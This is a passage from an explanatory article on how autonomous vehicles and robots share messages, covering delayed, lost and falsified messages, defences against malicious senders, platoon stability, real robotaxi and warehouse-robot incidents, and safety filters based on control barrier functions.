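$$16 \times 44 \times 2 = 1{,}408 \text{ bytes per second}.$$

This excludes radio overhead, and the text format that Peng and colleagues used in practice took 4,231 bytes. V2X-WAM, the planner described earlier that receives compressed feature maps, needs about 98,000 bytes.

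On the same recorded traffic scenes, OmniV2X's paths were 0.86 metres from the recorded ones on average, and V2X-WAM's were 0.97 metres away. The collision rates, 0.06% for OmniV2X and 0.01% for V2X-WAM, are too low to compare reliably.

The messages contributed little to this accuracy. They reduced the average error by only 5.6%, or by 11.9% on a set of hard cases. Training on a large collection of ordinary single-car drives mattered much more. Without it, the average error was 1.56 metres. Peng and colleagues also found that a delay of half a second left the error almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the system tolerates delay, because the planner depends so little on its messages.

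The researchers also tried the planner on a real car in a car park, where it slowed early for a pedestrian who appeared from behind a vehicle. But the V2X messages in that test were virtual ones they had added. OmniV2X shows that a learned planner can read standard messages and still match planners that use feature maps, but it provides less evidence that the messages make the planner's driving safer.

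### Private codes or public ones?

The best argument for learned codes comes from Yang and colleagues' tests on real recordings, in which feature maps improved detection much more than lists of objects did. The simulated driving tests described earlier showed no such advantage.

A private code works only when two cars of the same make meet. With five makers of equal size, that is one meeting in five. If each maker also has three incompatible versions on the road in equal numbers, it is one in fifteen. A code shared by all makers would work everywhere, but they would have to keep it fixed, like the fields of a basic safety message, so it could no longer improve with each round of training. Engineers would also find it harder to inspect than a field marked "speed".

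Every car could send standard messages and add feature maps for partners that pass a test like HyDRA's. For robot arms in one factory, or a fleet with one owner, a private code is less of a problem because the owner can update all the machines together. Fixed messages are a better basis for communication between unrelated cars on the road, since the existing evidence doesn't show that learned codes lead to better driving.

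Two cars can use the same message format and still disagree on who goes first. SIGN-MAPPO works because all its cars rank requests to go with the same formula. Suppose one maker's cars give most weight to waiting time and another's to distance from the stop line. If a car of the first make has waited longer and a car of the second is closer to the line, each will read both requests correctly, rank itself first and drive into the crossing.

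## What happens when a message is late, lost or false?

Two cars that share a message format and a rule for who goes first can still crash if a message is late, lost or false. These faults affect both learned and hand-designed messages, but a receiver can correct some of them more easily if it knows what each number in the message means.

### Late messages

A car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds, so if its message takes that long to arrive, the position in it is 2 metres out of date. When the message also contains the car's velocity and the time of sending, the receiver can estimate where the car is now. If the car has been braking or accelerating since then, the estimate is off by

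$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, a\, t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration and $t$ the delay. For a car that starts braking at 8 m/s² right after sending, the error is 4 centimetres after 100 milliseconds, 1 metre after half a second and 4 metres after a full second.

Decisions, by contrast, go out of date suddenly. "I am waiting" becomes wrong as soon as the sender starts to move. A receiver also can't apply the formula to a learned message, because none of the message's numbers is labelled as the speed. The receiver has to learn how to use late messages by getting them in training.

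In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained cars with late messages, although the messages are hand-designed. In the system, RSR-RSMARL, each car shares its position, speed and acceleration, and any lane markings and obstacles it has detected. The car's network then picks a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or braking. During training in the CARLA simulator, the program delays every message by a fixed number of steps or by a random number between zero and five. A safety filter checks each manoeuvre, changes any that would break a stated safety condition, and keeps extra distance to allow for outdated positions.

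With a delay of two steps, the full RSR-RSMARL system had 2 collisions over 50 test episodes. An earlier system with a filter but no delays in training had 15, and RSR-RSMARL without the filter had 42. These are probably totals, although Smith and colleagues describe them as averages, because 42 crashes per episode is hard to believe. Longer delays didn't make the results worse. Cars with a five-step delay had one collision and the highest efficiency score, and cars with random delays had no collisions. The efficiency result is odd and suggests that the scores also vary for reasons unrelated to delay.

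The researchers then moved the trained policies to one-tenth-scale cars on two miniature tracks with up to two obstacles. Cars that had trained with delays had no collisions. Cars without messages had one collision in each test with obstacles and took 7% to 14% longer to finish. This is only weak evidence about long delays, because messages between the model cars took 10 to 20 milliseconds to arrive, while Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 milliseconds on real vehicle networks. The model cars also sent only five messages a second, so the latest information could be 200 milliseconds old before the next message went out.

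Messages also reduced how often the safety filter intervened, from 18.7% to 11.4%. The policy proposed fewer unsafe actions when it had information about what nearby cars were doing. But the filter uses the same messages to locate those cars, so one wrong position can both lead the policy to propose an unsafe action and prevent the filter from blocking it.

In tests of cooperative perception, delay sometimes does little harm. *CoopOcc* (2026) presents a system that divides the space around a car into small blocks and predicts what each contains. When the shared data was one second late, the system's average score fell only from 62.75% to 60.29%, and its score for whether blocks were occupied barely changed. Most of a street doesn't move in a second, so an average over all blocks reveals little about how well the system locates a car that has moved 20 metres in that time.

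Errors in the sender's own position or heading can do more damage than delays. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) tests cooperative perception on simulated boats. With typical errors of 1.2 metres in position and 1.2° in heading, every method of sharing performed worse than a boat on its own. Delays of up to 0.6 seconds did less harm than these position errors.

### Lost messages

The simplest protection against loss is to send a message several times. If each try fails independently with a probability of 10%, three tries all fail with probability

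$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or once in a thousand. But losses often come in bursts, for example while a lorry blocks the signal or another transmitter drowns it out. Suppose the channel still loses 10% of messages, but half of these losses happen in bursts long enough to cover all three tries. Then a burst is under way 5% of the time, and all three tries fail about 50 times in a thousand.

Spacing the tries further apart helps, but the receiver may have to wait longer. Even with 100 milliseconds between tries, the third goes out 200 milliseconds after the first, by which time a car travelling at 20 m/s has moved 4 metres. Repeating messages also adds traffic to a channel that may be losing them because it is already too full.

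At the crossing, the first car could wait for a reply before it goes. If its message or the reply gets lost, it stays where it is, so the loss causes a delay rather than a crash. But the second car has no way to check whether its reply arrived, so it has to wait until it detects the first car moving or an agreed time has passed. Further confirmations don't remove this uncertainty, because the last one can always get lost.

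### How a braking error grows along a line of cars

Lost messages are especially dangerous in a *platoon*, a line of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space. Seven truck makers in a European project have already demonstrated mixed-brand platoons on test tracks and public roads, according to *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (Chen and Cetinkaya, 2025).

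In a common design, each vehicle uses radar to measure the gap ahead and also receives a hand-designed message with the acceleration that the vehicle in front is about to apply. When the leader brakes, this happens:

1. The second vehicle receives the message and brakes almost immediately, before its gap has shrunk much.
2. If the message gets lost, the second vehicle keeps using the last value it received. It reacts only when its radar measures a shrinking gap.
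3. By then it is too close, so it has to brake harder than the leader did.
4. The third vehicle now has to respond to this harder braking. If it also lacks a message, it may have to brake harder still.

A platoon is *string stable* if disturbances don't grow as they travel from the first vehicle to the last. Suppose the error in each gap is $g$ times the error in the gap ahead. In a platoon of ten vehicles, an error of 1 metre in the first gap becomes $g^8$ metres in the ninth, which is 0.43 metres if $g = 0.9$ and 2.1 metres if $g = 1.1$. Human drivers produce traffic jams with no obvious cause by amplifying small disturbances in the same way.

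In June 2026, Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues (2026), in *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays*, worked out how much delay a platoon can tolerate if the delays vary at random. They measure a disturbance by the total energy of a vehicle's control signal, and call a platoon string stable if no vehicle increases this energy on average. They prove that this holds for suitably tuned vehicles if

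$$\mathbb{E}[\tan(\gamma v)] \le \frac{1}{\tan(\gamma \tau)}.$$

Here $v$ is the delay of a message, $\tau$ is the longest time between two transmissions, and $\gamma$ depends on the vehicles and their controllers. In the paper's example, vehicles keep a gap of 0.6 seconds plus 2.5 metres, or 14.5 metres at 20 m/s, and $\gamma$ is about 6.58. Both $v$ and $\tau$ must stay below 238 milliseconds, where the tangent becomes infinite.

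If the vehicles transmit at least every 200 milliseconds, the right-hand side is 0.26, and a constant delay passes the test up to about 39 milliseconds. A mixture in which 90% of messages take 10 milliseconds and 10% take 100 also passes, because the left-hand side is only 0.14. A platoon can therefore tolerate occasional long delays if most messages arrive quickly.

The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives and that delays are independent of one another, so it doesn't cover bursts of interference. A single lost message can leave a vehicle without an update for 400 milliseconds, well beyond the 238-millisecond limit. The platoon may still be stable, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

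String stability isn't enough to prevent a crash either, because a disturbance can shrink from one vehicle to the next and still be larger than the first gap. Chen and Cetinkaya simulated ten vehicles driving at 30 m/s, about 18 metres apart, and sending messages every tenth of a second. The leader brakes suddenly while messages get lost, either at random or seven in a row. During seven losses in a row, each vehicle travels up to 21 metres without a message from the one ahead. All the controller settings they compared were string stable, but some were safer than others in this emergency.

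There is less evidence on learned messages in platoons. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Peake, McCalmon and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated cars trained to follow a leader that repeatedly braked and sped up. In one version, every car constantly broadcast its network's internal state. In the other, the cars learned when to send a message and what to include. The researchers then simulated interference on part of the road, which neither version had encountered in training. In a platoon of five, three of the cars that broadcast constantly were in rear-end collisions, while the cars that chose when to send had none.

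The selective cars probably coped better because many of their messages were already close to zero, so a missing message was a familiar input. Peake and colleagues tested only one simple scenario on a grid, using the best of several training runs. Still, the result suggests that a policy should be trained with missing or near-zero messages if it will later have to drive when messages are lost.

Lost data can also leave holes in a shared feature map. In October 2026, *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* compared two methods for handling maps that are both late and incomplete. The earlier method, LRCP, shifts old features to where they should be now, while the new one makes only cautious corrections. With losses but no delay, LRCP scored 0.655 and the new method 0.652. When the data was also half a second late, LRCP's score fell to 0.598 and the new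 method's to 0.622.

### What one false sender can do

A message can arrive on time and intact and still be wrong. The sender may have a faulty sensor, or somebody may have taken control of the sender. The receiver may then detect a car that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with V2VNet, the feature-map sharing system described earlier. One car sent a map almost indistinguishable from a correct one. Random changes of the same size had no effect on detection, but changes chosen to mislead the receiver severely impaired it. The table shows average precision in percent. In the columns marked "mean", V2VNet averages its neighbours' contributions as usual. In the other columns, it takes the median, the middle value.

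| Cars, including the receiver | Mean, all correct | Mean, one false | Median, all correct | Median, one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

A false message does less harm when there are more correct senders. With six cars, taking the median recovers most of the loss, but it lowers the score by about two points when every message is correct. With two cars, it hardly helps, because there is no correct majority to outweigh the false map. These figures assume that the false sender fully knows the receiver's network. Without full knowledge, it lowered the two-car score only to about 72.

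*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, examines false information about one chosen spot on the road. In each of 300 simulated scenes, one malicious sender tried to make the receiver detect a vehicle that didn't exist, and in another 300 it tried to hide a real one.

| What the cars share | Nonexistent vehicle appears | Real vehicle disappears |
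|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Hand-designed messages that list objects have a considerable safety advantage over feature maps because a false sender can hardly ever use them to hide a real vehicle. The receiver keeps an object if any car reports it, so one correct report is enough. Feature maps lack this protection because the receiver combines their numbers before identifying objects. Object lists don't protect against invented vehicles, however.

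The researchers also ran recordings of three real cars on a test track through driving software. In one case, the software stopped for a vehicle that didn't exist. In another, the false data hid a vehicle and the software pulled out in front of it, which would have caused a collision.

### Why signing messages isn't enough

Digital signatures are the standard protection against forged messages. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone alters the message on the way or sends one in another car's name, the check fails.

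A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. A car with a misaligned camera still puts a valid signature on the wrong positions it sends. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who controls a car can also change the data before the car's software protects the message.

Receivers still need signatures, because many checks on a message's content compare it with messages from other senders. Without signatures, one sender could pose as five and outvote four correct ones. Each car must also be able to sign as only one sender at a time. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't say which algorithms were affected, so it isn't publicly known whether vehicle signatures are among them.

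### Comparing reports

Zhang and colleagues' defence checks for contradictions between cars. Along with its usual data, each car sends a simple map, about 10 KB in size, that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver combines the maps and raises an alarm if it has detected an object where another car's map shows free space, or if a map shows something on the road where it has detected nothing. The whole check takes 92 milliseconds.

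This check caught 91.5% of the false data in the headline result, with false alarms in under 3% of cases. The detailed results for each kind of false data are lower, at 81% to 84%. In the replayed recordings, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

A late map can look like a false one, because the vehicles in it have since moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore shift the moving objects in each map to the current time before comparing it with the others. In a test with timing errors of 100 milliseconds, the check found 60% of wrongly added objects with this correction and 35% without it.

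The method also needs at least one car that can see the spot and report it correctly. If a false sender reports a pedestrian behind the parked van and no other car can see there, nothing contradicts the report. Even when the maps conflict, the receiver may not be able to tell which sender is wrong.

Newer systems try to learn which senders are reliable. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes one that learns how well each pair of cars' observations normally agree, then gives less weight to a sender whose observations don't match that pattern. However, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) finds that subtle changes to an object's reported position can evade existing checks, and proposes a check on individual objects that detects them better.

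### Trying different groups of senders

A receiver can look for a group of senders that it can safely use, instead of judging each message separately. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea with a system called ROBOSAC. The receiver first runs its detector on its own data. It then picks a random group of senders, runs the detector again with their data added, and compares the two results. If the results differ too much, it drops the group and tries another.

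A larger group of senders provides more information, but the receiver needs longer to find one with no false senders. If one of five senders is false, a random pair contains only correct senders 60% of the time, so the receiver needs 1.7 tries on average. A random group of four contains only correct senders 20% of the time, which raises the average to five tries. If two of the five are false, every group of four includes at least one false sender.

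A correct message can also fail this comparison, because a useful report, such as one of a pedestrian behind the van, changes what the receiver detects. The receiver therefore has to tolerate some difference, so small falsehoods can pass too.

*CP-uniGuard* (2025) extends the idea with a way of choosing groups without the receiver knowing beforehand how common false senders are. *GLST* (2026) deals with several false senders at once, which is harder because their messages can support one another. Tu and colleagues found that, with six cars, two false senders lowered V2VNet's score to 64.0 when they acted separately and to 54.5 when they coordinated.

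Tu and colleagues also trained the network on false messages. With four cars, a network trained against one false sender scored 90.0 when one was present, almost the same as with none. With three false senders, it scored 75.3, while a network trained against three scored 88.5. The second network also lost almost nothing when all senders were correct. But engineers have to know in advance what kind of false message to train against.

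### A guarantee based on majorities

None of these methods comes with a proof that it will work against a new kind of false message. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) provides one for a different approach, and it holds whatever the false messages contain, as long as there aren't too many of them.

During training, an agent receives only a random group of $k$ messages at each step and learns to act on those. After training, it runs the same policy once for every possible group of $k$ messages. If the action is a number, such as a speed, the agent uses the median of the results. If it has to choose from a list, such as go or wait, it takes the action that comes up most often.

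For the median, the guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain only correct messages. With $n$ senders, of which at most $C$ are false, this means

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

The left side counts the groups without a false message, and the right side is half of all groups. For five senders, the numbers are:

| Messages per group | All groups | All-correct groups, one false sender | All-correct groups, two false senders |
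|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that considers one message at a time can therefore withstand two false senders out of five. If it considers pairs, it can withstand only one, because one false sender leaves 6 of the 10 pairs correct, while two leave only 3. Groups of three don't meet the condition even with one false sender. Larger groups let the policy combine more information, but the guarantee covers fewer false senders.

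Suppose a car works out a speed from each message it receives, then combines the results. Three correct messages give 8, 9 and 10 m/s, and two false ones each give 30 m/s. The average is 17.4 m/s, but the median is 10 m/s. If a third false message giving 30 m/s replaced one of the correct ones, the median would rise to 30 m/s.

The guarantee only ensures that the chosen speed lies between the lowest and highest speeds the policy produces from groups of correct messages. If the policy chooses poorly even with correct messages, the median can be just as poor.

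Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated agents that searched for food and told each other what they had found. Each agent received eight messages and considered them in pairs. With two false senders, 15 of the 28 pairs were correct, just enough for the guarantee. The agents did about as well with one or two false senders as with none. Agents without the defense sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

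This test used hand-designed messages. The method also protected learned messages in a separate test, where agents each saw part of an image and had to classify the whole. Neither test involved cars. 100 senders would form 4,950 pairs, too many to go through for every decision. The agent can use a random sample of pairs instead, but then the guarantee holds only with high probability.

### The warning that nobody can confirm

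Majority methods rely on overlap between what the senders know, but on the road a message is often most useful when it reports something the other senders can't see. Suppose five cars send messages, and only one of them can see a pedestrian behind a van. The receiver would choose a speed of 0 based on that car's message and 10 m/s based on each of the others. Taking the median protects the receiver from a single false message, but here it also discards the one true warning, and the receiver drives on at 10 m/s.

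A car could instead treat warnings differently from reports that the road is clear. It would slow down after a single unconfirmed warning, but speed up or enter a crossing only if its own sensors or several senders confirmed that it was safe. CoSel, the planner that uses shared object lists as a check, already works somewhat like this. Each additional object can only lower the estimated safety of a path, so an invented pedestrian can't make a path look safer than it is.

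Under such a rule, a false sender could still make cars brake for no reason. A needless stop is usually better than hitting a pedestrian, but it can block a road or cause a rear-end collision, especially in a closely spaced platoon. An engineer could limit the harm by having the car brake gently on an unconfirmed warning and brake hard only once a second source confirms the danger. But gentle braking may not be enough if the pedestrian is real and steps out a second later.

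## Which coordination failures have already happened?

Warehouse robots have collided, and driverless taxis have stopped together and blocked streets. No company or authority explaining the incidents below mentions learned messages between machines. The machines followed commands from a central computer, requested human help or reacted to their surroundings.

### A collision under central control

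On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on top of the storage grid at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), the collision started a fire that damaged less than 1% of the grid and injured no one. But about 800 staff had to leave the building, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 100 firefighters needed until after 2 a.m. the next day to bring the fire under control. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) puts the losses at about 300,000 orders, or £35 million of revenue.

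Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes a central system that plans every route for these robots, so they don't negotiate with each other. The system contacts each robot ten times a second. A robot needs clearance to enter a grid square and reports when it has left one. Robots pass each other at 8 m/s with less than a centimetre to spare. At that speed a robot travels 80 centimetres between contacts, so the system has to reserve space in advance. It uses machine learning to plan routes, but a clearance has a fixed meaning.

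Such reservations should prevent collisions even when a robot breaks down. Perhaps the controller cleared two robots for the same square, or one robot moved without clearance or reported a square free too early. Ocado did not explain in its statements which of these happened, if any. According to Davey (2021), Ocado's chairman Tim Steiner told reporters that the company had changed the robots at Erith, but he gave no technical details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the robots failed to coordinate or one of them was faulty.

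### Cars that stop when they lose contact

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a fleet-wide failure in San Francisco in late June 2022. Wired reported from internal messages that, over about 90 minutes, nearly 60 cars stopped after losing contact with a company server. As many as 20 ended up in one jam, and staff had to move cars by hand. Cruise apologised for an issue that had made its vehicles cluster together. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district. The company said a large event had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars.

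A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

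Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, but by early September the company hadn't published the cause of the stoppage or the repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu (2026) told investors in August about a "systematic review" of its driving systems and procedures. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states without naming an official source that the cars lost their link to Baidu's cloud computers and followed a rule to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions.

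Chinese regulators reacted more visibly by halting new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to cope on their own when a link fails.

The Wuhan incident only partly fits the definition of a coordination failure. A car that stops in the middle lane of a fast road is dangerous even if every other car keeps moving. If the reported cause is right, this was mainly one fault that affected many cars at once.

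### The San Francisco power cut

The failure of Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025 fits the definition better and is much better documented. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when a car's software has low confidence, it may send a remote employee a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer.

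In January, Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, at first without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars stood still at dark intersections. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the intersection, and others had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

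Over the whole period, its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark traffic lights.

The harm fell largely on the city's emergency services. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company review of city documents, reports that six cars blocked a crossing at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed a fire crew on its way to the burning substation. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

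It makes sense for one unsure car to ask for help, but this stops working when too many ask at once. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait seven and a half minutes. The waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which can leave other cars needing help too.

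Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Suppose car A can't leave the crossing until car B moves, and B is waiting for an answer from staff. Staff have to answer B first, because answering A doesn't free either car. Smith argues that finding the right order may be difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. If A and B are each waiting for the other to move, answering both may not be enough, and one of them has to back up.

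Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when cars suddenly send more questions about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer questions. This mark is in effect a hand-designed message from the centre that gives the cars many answers in advance. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

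Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again in 2026. In July, some ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These are weaker examples of coordination failure, since an empty battery or a flooded street would also stop a single car.

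### Cars that honk at each other

In August 2024, people living next to a Waymo car park in San Francisco complained that the cars were honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo told reporters it had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. The honk can alert an inattentive human driver on the street, but in the car park many cars with the same rule were manoeuvring in a small space, so they kept setting each other off. The honking cost neighbours sleep but did no other harm, and Waymo changed the software.

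If Waymo's explanation is complete, the honking wasn't quite a feedback loop, because the cars were responding to other cars reversing rather than to their honks. The stoppages during the power cut came closer to one, because waiting cars added to the congestion that made other cars stop.

### Machines that are too similar

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) gives three reasons why agents with a common goal may still miscoordinate. Their strategies may be incompatible, like those of the language models that pulled over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. They may have trouble learning whose action led to success. Or they may have interacted too rarely to learn how their partners behave.

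None of these explains the power cut well, because Waymo's cars had the same owner and compatible rules. The trouble came from many of them making the same request at once. Hammond and colleagues classify this separately, as correlated failure among similar agents, and treat feedback loops as another distinct risk. The incidents on real roads so far look more like these two risks than like miscoordination in Hammond's narrower sense.

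Even if each car rarely needs help, a remote team can be overwhelmed when many cars need it at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If they need it independently, about ten need it at any moment and almost never more than 25, so a team that can handle 25 requests is almost always large enough. If the same events affect every car, all 1,000 need help together 1% of the time. The average is still ten, but the same team can't handle 1,000 requests at once.

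Cars that depend on one server have the same problem even if their software differs. If a city's cars came from several makers, each with its own software and servers, they would be less likely to all stop together. But the makers might use different rules for who goes first, which can cause the incompatibility that Hammond and colleagues describe.

### How often do robotaxis crash?

Robotaxis otherwise have few crashes, at least in Waymo's case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared them with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. They had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06 per million, so the reduction is

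$$1 - \frac{1.28}{4.06} \approx 68\%.$$

The hardest part of the comparison was deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that they thought a person would have reported to the police. This relied on their judgement, but Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes at the human rate, more than three times the 64 the researchers counted. Because 64 is a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76% due to chance alone.

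Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. The human drivers were in the same places during the same years, but a taxi fleet may use different roads at different times of day. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo provided its driverless mileage.

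A low crash rate doesn't rule out serious coordination failures, because a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching anything isn't counted as a crash. The study also ended a year before the power cut. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco's city government now thinks that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it keeps them away from large events.

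### Would messages between cars have helped?

In its two accounts of the power cut, Waymo describes cars asking staff for help but doesn't mention messages between cars, though its cars may still exchange them. Most of the vehicles they meet have human drivers and no vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio, so the cars must avoid most crashes by watching others and following traffic rules. V2V would have to improve on a crash rate that is already about a third of that of human drivers. It could still help with dangers a car can't see, such as the pedestrian behind the parked van.

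During the power cut, a car that had just crossed safely could have told the next one, which might then have asked for help less often. Waymo's new regional mark does something similar without linking the cars. With just one hand-designed field, a stopped car could also broadcast whether it was giving way or waiting for an answer, so the cars behind it would know whether to wait or drive around it.

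Cruise's cars got stuck when a link failed. Cars that rely on learned messages could get stuck in the same way, unless each car can still get out of the way of traffic without them.

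## How could such a system be shown to be safe?

Engineers can run the system many times and count the failures, but a record with no failures only limits how high the true failure rate could be. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 100 trials, this is 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so after 100 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. More generally, the *rule of three* puts this limit at about $3/n$.

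This limit applies to the 100 collision-free test runs of MAPS, the crossing system with a central broadcast. To show with the same confidence that cars crash less than once in a million crossings, engineers would need three million crossings without a crash. A simulator can run that many, but the result holds only for situations like the simulated ones.

Communication multiplies the work, because two networks can fail together even if each does well with copies of itself. Suppose ten makers each have five software versions on the road. These 50 versions form

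$$\frac{50 \times 49}{2} + 50 = 1{,}275$$

pairings, counting each version with itself. At three million crossings per pairing, that makes 3.8 billion. Each additional version adds at least 51 pairings, and there are already 22,100 possible groups of three.

### A filter that checks every action

Since tests can't cover everything, engineers also try to prove that certain failures can't happen. Proofs about a large neural network are difficult, so engineers often put a small safety filter behind it and prove properties of the filter instead.

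A common tool is the *control barrier function*, a formula $h(x)$ that is zero or more when the situation $x$ is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter more cautious. While $h$ is large, the filter allows the situation to get worse quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of decline also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. If the policy proposes an action $u^{\text{ref}}$ that breaks this condition, the filter picks the closest action $u$ that satisfies it by minimising $\lVert u - u^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$. Smith and colleagues used this kind of filter on their model cars.

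Take a car at speed $v$ with a gap $d$ to the car in front. The engineer wants a gap of at least 5 metres plus 1.5 seconds of driving, so

$$h = d - 1.5v - 5.$$

At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, $h$ is 5. If the front car drives at speed $v_f$ and the rear car accelerates at $a$, then $\dot h = v_f - v - 1.5a$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the filter's condition becomes

$$a \le \frac{v_f - v + 0.5h}{1.5}.$$

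The table shows what happens when the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s².

| Speed of the front car | Highest permitted acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | +1.7 m/s² | The car accelerates as proposed |
| 15 m/s | −1.7 m/s² | The filter makes the car brake |
| 5 m/s | −8.3 m/s² | The car can't brake hard enough to comply |

In the last row, a crash is still avoidable. If the front car keeps driving at 5 m/s and the rear car brakes fully, the gap shrinks by only 14 metres. But the proof no longer applies, because it assumes that a permitted action always exists.

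### What the proof assumes

When no permitted action exists, Smith and colleagues' system makes an emergency stop, which can be dangerous if another car is close behind. Crowds make the problem worse. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) notes that the limits for several neighbours can conflict and leave a robot with no permitted action. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) addresses how to certify in advance that a permitted action always exists.

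It also covers how to divide responsibility between the machines. Suppose two cars must brake by a combined 4 m/s² to stay safe. If each maker's filter provides half, they meet that requirement. If one maker assumes that its car is responsible for only 30% and the other assumes 50%, the combined braking is only 3.2 m/s², which is unsafe even though each filter works as its maker intended.

The proof also requires a correct model of the vehicle. A filter that commands braking at 6 m/s² can't protect a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road.

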